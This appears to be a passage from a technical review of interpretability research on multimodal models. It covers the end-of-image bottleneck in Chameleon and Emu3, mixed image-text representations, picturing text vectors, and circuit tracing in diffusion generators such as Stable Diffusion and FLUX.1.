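Blocking one token nearly eliminated Chameleon-7B's ability to write captions and lowered the 34-billion-parameter version's captioning score from 0.47 to 0.01. Blocking the same token made almost no difference in the four models built on language models. In Chameleon, blocking the last ordinary image token, which received more attention, lowered accuracy on VQAv2 only from 0.51 to 0.42, so the amount of attention a token receives doesn't fully explain the effect of blocking it.

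Emu3 fits the pattern less well. Blocking the ordinary image tokens lowered its VQAv2 score more (by 0.15) than blocking the end-of-image token did (by 0.09). This contradicts Serra and colleagues' statement that the end-of-image block caused the larger decline in both native models. They also write that Emu3's performance fell by roughly half across tasks, but on VQAv2 it fell by only 16%. For captions, the end-of-image token clearly mattered more.

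This may be because captioning mainly requires the gist of a picture, whereas a question may be about a small detail that the end-of-image token leaves out. Chameleon-7B also lost some accuracy on VQAv2 without access to the ordinary image tokens. Salazar and colleagues' experiments on adapter models showed that the route from image to answer can depend on the task, and the same may well be true here.

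The zeros for LLaVA and Janus also call for caution. A model that answered normally without seeing the picture would still get some questions right, especially yes-or-no questions. Pixtral and VILA-U scored nearly 0.4 with their image tokens blocked. LLaVA's score of 0.00 suggests that the block also disrupted the model's ability to give a sensible answer, so the score probably exaggerates how much the missing information mattered.

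### Turning a flamingo into an owl

Knockout shows that Chameleon needs the end-of-image token. To test whether changing that token is enough to change the answer, Serra and colleagues used activation patching with ten pairs of animals, such as flamingos and great grey owls. They recorded the token's vector for an owl and inserted it into a run on a photograph of a flamingo. The other image tokens still came from the flamingo, and the text could still attend to them.

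In the most effective layers, patching made the new animal more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. Patching the same token in LLaVA had no measurable effect.

A second measure compared all the possible next words:

similarity = Σᵢ min(qᵢ, pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability of word i after patching and pᵢ is its probability for an actual photograph of the new animal. If patching gives "owl" 0.7, "flamingo" 0.2 and everything else 0.1, and the owl photograph gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9. The highest value was 0.86 for Chameleon and 0.70 for Emu3, so the patch reproduced most of the model's prediction as well as the choice between two names.

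Patching worked only after about the first 30% of the layers. In earlier layers, the token was presumably still collecting information, so later layers could overwrite the owl with the flamingo.

This result helps researchers find circuits because they don't have to match positions in two photographs. The end-of-image token represents the whole picture and has a fixed place in the sequence, so they can swap it between any two photographs. Some image experiments in Chameleon can therefore be almost as clean as the ones Wang and colleagues ran on names.

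### Three causes that occur together

Serra and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck results from the combination of training from scratch, generating images, and using an image tokenizer that records local visual detail instead of meaning. Their comparison of models doesn't isolate the effect of each factor.

| Model | Starting point | Generates images | Image input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Random weights | Yes | Discrete tokens for local detail |
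| LLaVA, Pixtral | Language model | No | Vectors from an image encoder |
| Janus | Language model | Yes | Vectors from the encoder SigLIP |
| VILA-U | Language model | Yes | Discrete tokens based partly on SigLIP |

Janus and VILA-U generate images but have no bottleneck, so image generation isn't enough to cause one. VILA-U also uses discrete tokens, so those aren't enough either. The models that started from random weights were also the only ones that used a tokenizer for local detail, so either the random start or the tokenizer could be the main cause.

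Emu3 is also weaker evidence than Chameleon because Serra and colleagues had to alter it. Its developers had released one version for generating images and another for understanding them. The researchers fine-tuned the image-generating version on questions, captions and 150,000 examples of instructions about images, and some of the route from image to text may have formed then. Testing the released version for understanding images would show whether the bottleneck exists without this fine-tuning.

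The researchers also showed that the bottleneck isn't inevitable by fine-tuning Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking attention to the end-of-image token. Afterwards, the models performed nearly as well without the token as with it. Fine-tuning on the same examples without blocking attention left the bottleneck in place.

Serra and colleagues nevertheless call the bottleneck "a structural consequence" of training a model to generate images from such low-level tokens. That seems too strong, because a small amount of further training opened other routes without any change to the tokenizer or the original training. The three factors may make a bottleneck likely, but a model can have the same architecture and tokenizer without one.

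Other models could help separate the causes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that represents images as discrete tokens, as Chameleon and Emu3 do, but builds on an existing text model. A bottleneck in that model would suggest that bottlenecks don't require training from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compares models that join the modalities early with models that join them late, all trained from scratch, and reports similar losses for the same compute. Attention knockout on those models would show whether the way images enter the model matters when the training history is the same.

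The best existing comparison for image generation is in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026). They use "native" for models that take in and produce pixels directly. Starting from the same pretrained language model, they trained versions to understand images, to generate them, or to do both.

The effect of adding image generation depended on which weights the image tokens shared with text. When all tokens used the language model's layers, the average score on questions that rely heavily on vision and spatial reasoning rose from 60.7 to 61.8, but the quality of generated images fell. When image tokens had their own branch, the score fell from 59.5 to 57.5 and image generation improved. Wu and colleagues' versions with and without image generation are well suited to testing for a bottleneck, though they didn't look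 for one.

### What happens before and after the bottleneck

Finding the route from image to text doesn't explain how the end-of-image token comes to represent a flamingo, or how later layers turn that representation into a word. A circuit would have to include the heads that read the image tokens, the features they write to the end-of-image token and the components that use those features. The patching experiment swaps the whole vector, so it can't distinguish a feature for flamingos from features for pink feathers and long legs.

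Serra and colleagues' results contradict the expectation that joint training merges the representations of images and text, but the bottleneck they found doesn't show that Chameleon uses different circuits for the same task in pictures and text. Nikankin and colleagues compared the circuits for the two in adapter models, but Serra and colleagues didn't do so in Chameleon. Once the number of bananas reaches the text positions, Chameleon could process it with the same components whether it came from a picture or a list.

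They also cover only the direction from image to text. When Chameleon generates an image from a caption, the end-of-image token comes after the image, so it can't carry information from the caption into the image. The text must influence the image tokens by some other route, which Serra and colleagues didn't study.

### How much adapter models mix images and text

Adapter models mix the modalities more than Chameleon does, but they may still keep most of their activations apart. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, studied this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Instead of looking for directions that apply everywhere, as a sparse autoencoder does, they divided the activations in a layer into 8,192 neighbourhoods. An activation x in neighbourhood k has the form

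x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the neighbourhood, Wₖ contains ten directions along which its members vary, and z gives the position along them. The researchers assigned each activation to its most probable neighbourhood and called a neighbourhood mixed if neither images nor text made up at least 80% of its members. They sampled the same number of image and text tokens from each captioned picture, so the larger number of image tokens couldn't decide the result.

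| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 mixed (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 mixed (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

LLaVA joins the modalities late, while Qwen3-VL has an early peak, a sharp drop and a small recovery. Kachko and colleagues connect the early peak with Qwen3-VL's DeepStack design, which adds information from several levels of the image encoder to the language model's early layers. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers tested only three layers in each model, so they could also have missed peaks. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat layer 20, where Yang and colleagues first saw combined features in Gemma 3, as typical of adapter models.

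Even at the highest point, fewer than 6% of neighbourhoods were mixed. Some of the mixed ones had a clear meaning. One in LLaVA contained pictures of rockets and words about launches, and one in Qwen3-VL contained pictures and mentions of polar bears.

A concept can also have an effect across modalities without a mixed neighbourhood. Kachko and colleagues moved activations towards the centre of a chosen neighbourhood and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 on a combination of fluency and match to the concept. In layer 8 of LLaVA, which had no mixed neighbourhoods, moving image tokens towards the centres of mainly text neighbourhoods scored 1.24, compared with 1.31 for mainly image neighbourhoods. The later layers could therefore use a text-like vector at an image position almost as well as an image-like one.

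These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 15 strengths for each neighbourhood and kept the best result. But they treated the other methods similarly, and steering with sparse-autoencoder directions scored only 0.23 in the image-to-image case. The experiment tests whether later layers can use a concept in either position, but gives little evidence about how they normally use it. Kachko and colleagues note that their method doesn't identify the circuits that produce the neighbourhoods, and they didn't apply it to Chameleon or Emu3.

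### Drawing what a word represents

Models that generate images offer another way to study how text representations relate to pictures. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) introduces V-LENS, which uses the model's own image generator to turn a text token's vector into a picture. For the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", the vector at "animal" produced a picture of an elephant, although neither the question nor the answer contained that word.

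The method puts the vector in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". Vectors from different layers have different averages and spreads, so it first adjusts them:

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖, with x = h − μ_ℓ

Here h is the vector from layer ℓ. The average vectors at layers ℓ and R are μ_ℓ and μ_R, and the method inserts the adjusted vector v at layer R. D rescales each coordinate to match its spread at layer R, and s_R sets the usual distance from the average. All these numbers come from ordinary text, so the method needs no training on pictures.

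Braun and colleagues applied it to six models, but not to Chameleon or Emu3. The clearest results came from words with two meanings. In a sentence about a whiskered seal and a red wax seal, for example, each "seal" should produce a different picture. Both pictures were right for 15 of 20 words in three of the models and for 11.5 to 12.5 in the other three. The half words come from averaging the results for two sentence orders. In the four models with a published chance level, pictures that ignored context would both have been right for about 6 to 8 words.

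Objects that the text described without naming were harder to draw. The test used 30 pairs of descriptions, and both descriptions in a pair ended in the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and a tree. The best model drew both objects correctly in eight pairs and the worst in two. Only two of the four models did clearly better than chance.

The method worked better on two-step questions like the one about the elephant. In five models, its pictures recovered the unnamed object from the last word of the description in at least two thirds of the questions. The logit lens and two related methods placed the object's name among the ten most likely words in at most four questions per model.

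It is less clear when the model identified the animal as an elephant. In BAGEL, one of the six models, the vector goes into layer 8 of 28. The vector might represent only "biggest land animal", and the many remaining layers could turn that into an elephant while preparing the picture. This is less of a concern for Show-o2, where the vector goes into layer 27 of 28. In Show-o2, the object was visible just before the answer in 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 but in none at layer 27, as one would expect if the model had switched from representing the animal to representing the continent.

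Braun and colleagues tested whether these vectors affect text answers by training small additions to the text layers so that the models would produce the right pictures. For example, one story put white bread in a toaster, and the target picture showed brown toast. In Show-o2, the share of correct text answers on the training stories rose from 36% to 50%, compared with 35% after training with wrong pictures. In HunyuanImage-3.0, it rose from 40% to 51%, but training with wrong pictures also raised it to 48%, so most of the gain probably didn't depend on what the pictures showed.

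They then copied the vectors for the subject of each story from the trained Show-o2 into the original. On 56 other stories, correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. The vectors that produce the pictures therefore also influence the answers, but the copied vectors may contain more than the pictures show. Braun and colleagues caution that a failed picture doesn't prove the concept is missing from the vector.

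## Circuits in text-to-image generators

Chameleon and Emu3 generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, just as they generate text. Many other text-to-image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over several steps. Their output has no logit for "cat" or "owl", so researchers must first decide what to trace a circuit from.

### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers mix noise into a real image x₀:

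xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and αₜ falls towards 0 as the step number t grows. The network receives xₜ, t and an encoded caption, and learns to predict ε. Suppose αₜ is 0.64, one value in the image is 0.5, and the noise there is −1. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network predicts the noise correctly, we can recover the original value as (−0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.

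When the input is almost pure noise, the model can only make a rough prediction, so it generates a picture by removing a little noise at a time, running the same network at every step. Newer models vary the formula but still work in repeated steps.

In Stable Diffusion, the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it. A CLIP text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which reach the image positions through cross-attention. Multimodal diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1 also update the text vectors. In the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1, image and text tokens form two streams with separate weights and exchange information only through joint attention. The next 38 blocks process all the tokens with shared weights.

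### Looking for a style in Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the embeddings of words such as "Van Gogh" so that this part of the prompt no longer affected the image. They then copied one layer's activations from the clean run into the noised run at every denoising step and checked whether the style came back. They measured this with CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt.

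Many U-Net layers could restore an attribute, but which layers did so depended on the attribute. The U-Net's first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer could restore attributes, and it did so at the last token of the corrupted words. Editing one matrix in that layer could also update a fact. After one such edit, the CLIP-Score between pictures generated from prompts about the US president and "Donald Trump" fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with "Joe Biden" rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit didn't work in the text encoder's other layers.

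The U-Net result is harder to interpret because a layer that restores a style may not be where the network stores it. U-Net activations contain the picture as it forms, so copying them may copy the picture itself. When Basu and colleagues corrupted the whole prompt, copying the activations of some layers could still bring back nearly the original image.

The single location in the text encoder is also specific to certain models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found none in SD-XL or DeepFloyd, which use different text encoders. They instead gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the target attribute, while the rest received the original. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough to remove a style, and two others controlled objects and facts. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention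 layers controlled style. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures and confirmed the intended change in 93% of their judgements. In DeepFloyd, however, the layers varied with the prompt, for example between the British monarch and the US president.

The 2023 study had concluded that cross-attention layers mattered little. The two findings may be compatible, because restoring one layer can't bring back a style that needs two layers together. The number of layers needed also depends on the style. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, four blocks were enough for about 80% of artists' styles, but Van Gogh's needed around 12.

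### Two heads that place an object

Finding the layers that control an attribute doesn't explain how they do it. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced the steps in small models they trained from scratch, using prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Because each picture showed two simple shapes on a grey background, ordinary image-processing software could check the colours, shapes and positions.

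One model received a fixed random vector for each word, plus information about word order. One of its cross-attention heads attended to the relation words and marked the part of the canvas where the first object should go. A head two layers later attended from the marked area to the word for the shape. Disabling the first head's attention to the relation words lowered accuracy on spatial relations from 67% to 33%. Disabling the second head's attention to the object words lowered accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%.

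A model with the pretrained text encoder T5 used a different circuit. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for the second shape, so masking the relation words had little effect. This circuit was also more fragile, as adding "the" before the second object lowered accuracy on spatial relations from 81% to 50%, while the model with random vectors stayed at about 85%. Two generators can draw the same pictures equally well with different circuits, and here the difference came from the text encoder.

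### Attribution graphs across two streams

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied transcoders and attribution graphs to two-stream generators. They mainly studied FLUX.1[schnell], which needs only four denoising steps. In each of the first 16 blocks, they trained one transcoder for the image MLP and another for the text MLP, each with 49,152 features. Training a group of six took about ten hours on one H100, so training all 32 would take a little over 50 hours.

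The MLPs receive different kinds of input as the noise disappears, so each transcoder first adjusts its input x to the step t:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. In two blocks where the researchers trained transcoders without this adjustment, the image transcoders were about as good. The text transcoders either had about twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

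The transcoders left 4–30% of the variance unexplained in the image stream and about 0.1–1% in the text stream. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the text MLPs perform simpler computations. Padding may also lower the text error, because the model extends every prompt to 512 tokens and most of the text training data came from padding. When the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, the images kept their general composition but changed in fine detail. The compressed images that the decoder turns into pixels had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals.

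An attribution graph for Haiku leads to a word's logit. In *DifFRACT*, it leads to one chosen feature, such as a feature for red regions, at one position and one denoising step. The quantity it explains is the feature's input before the ReLU. As in Haiku, the researchers hold attention fixed and add error terms. The contribution of an earlier feature i is

zᵢ × (g ⊙ gate) · dᵢ

where zᵢ is its activation, dᵢ is its decoder vector, g is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the residual stream, and gate is a set of multipliers that FLUX.1 applies to the MLP's output.

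The two streams share attention, so this formula also covers edges from text features to image features, such as an edge from a feature for the word "red" to a feature for red regions of the image.

The graphs are large because a feature can be active at many of the 1,024 image positions. Mazur and colleagues add up each feature's contributions over positions, which reduces a typical graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to 900. Pruning then reduces it to about 310. The sum can hide a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another. Computing one graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100, twice as long as for Gemma 3.

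### The prompt acts early

Mazur and colleagues computed graphs for 20 image features at all four steps. On average, text-stream nodes supplied 89.9% of the total edge strength at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The share of edges crossing between streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0%. FLUX.1[dev], a related model, showed a similar shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image-stream nodes' share rose only to 63.9%.

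These graphs don't connect one step to the next. By the last step, the input is a nearly finished picture, so a cat that the prompt introduced at the start now counts as image information. The shift therefore shows when the prompt acts directly, but it is weak evidence of how much of the picture the prompt determines.

An intervention supported this timing. Multiplying the activations of text features for "cat" by −30 removed the cat from 72% of 36 pictures when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

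### Testing the circuits on pictures

In these tests, only the MLPs containing the altered features used transcoders, and the rest of FLUX.1 ran normally. Annotators compared pictures made from the same starting noise with and without the intervention. They answered a fixed question without knowing which intervention they were looking at.

In one graph, a text feature for "dog" appeared to inhibit features for cats. Suppressing the dog features alone turned a dog into a cat in one of 36 pictures, and inverting the inhibiting text feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of pictures. This is good evidence that the inhibiting feature contributes, but the comparison isn't clean because the joint test also used weaker changes.

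The most careful test concerned objects with a usual colour. Asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. In the graph for the red image feature, text features on the words "stop sign" raised its input, while features for "white" lowered it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three text features, which they chose in four different ways. They tested eight prompts with 30 starting noises each:

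| Companion features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

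The graph's features did better at producing the requested colour than features that are often active with the red feature, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, though this result depends heavily on the prompt. Of their roughly 33 failures, 30 came from the blue strawberry prompt, where they destroyed the object in every picture. The researchers had also already shown that these features worked on three of the eight prompts.

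Mazur and colleagues first claimed in their abstract that circuit-guided interventions were "substantially more precise and effective" than standard steering with sparse autoencoders. They narrowed their claims in the revised paper, and the narrower claims fit the results better because they compared ways of choosing features only within their own transcoders.

Other experiments exposed failures. On prompts asking for five objects, the model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying features for "three" lowered this to 4.3, but amplifying features for "five" raised it to 6.4. The features seem to push the number up or down rather than set it to a specific value. Amplifying features for emptiness in "a room without a cat" removed the cat in only 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% without intervention. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but doesn't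 pass it on. However, the features also respond to "empty" and "abandoned", so they may represent empty rooms in general rather than the absence of a cat.

For image features, the labelled features in a pruned graph account for only 46% of the quantity the graph is meant to explain, and error terms account for another 30%. The graphs don't cover the last three two-stream blocks or the 38 shared blocks. Like the Haiku graphs, they don't explain attention. The examples came from a search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they don't show how often the method works.

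### Choosing what to measure

The input to a text-to-image generator is easier to edit than the input to a model that reads images, because a researcher can change one word of the prompt and keep the starting noise the same. The output is harder to score because it is a whole picture.

The results of the stop-sign experiment depend on the measure used. Choosing features by contrast with a neutral prompt was the best method for stopping the object from staying red, but it did worse than no intervention at producing the requested colour because it usually destroyed the object. A low CLIP-Score with "Van Gogh" is similarly ambiguous, since either the style could be gone or the picture could be ruined.

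Using a model instead of human judges doesn't remove the problem. In one experiment, Mazur and colleagues suppressed features for baseball-related things such as gloves and batters. Human annotators judged that a bat had lost its identity but kept its shape in 87.5% of pictures. The figure from a vision-language model was 37.5%, because it still classified many plain sticks as bats. The software that Wang, Fan and Pan used is more objective, but it works only for very simple pictures.

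*DifFRACT* traces from an internal feature, which gives it an exact number to explain. But a feature for red is not the same as a red stop sign in the finished picture, and the same feature may have different causes and effects at each denoising step. A circuit for the whole picture would have to follow the output of one step into the input of the next. In FLUX.1, that path runs through the 38 shared blocks, for which Mazur and colleagues have no transcoders.
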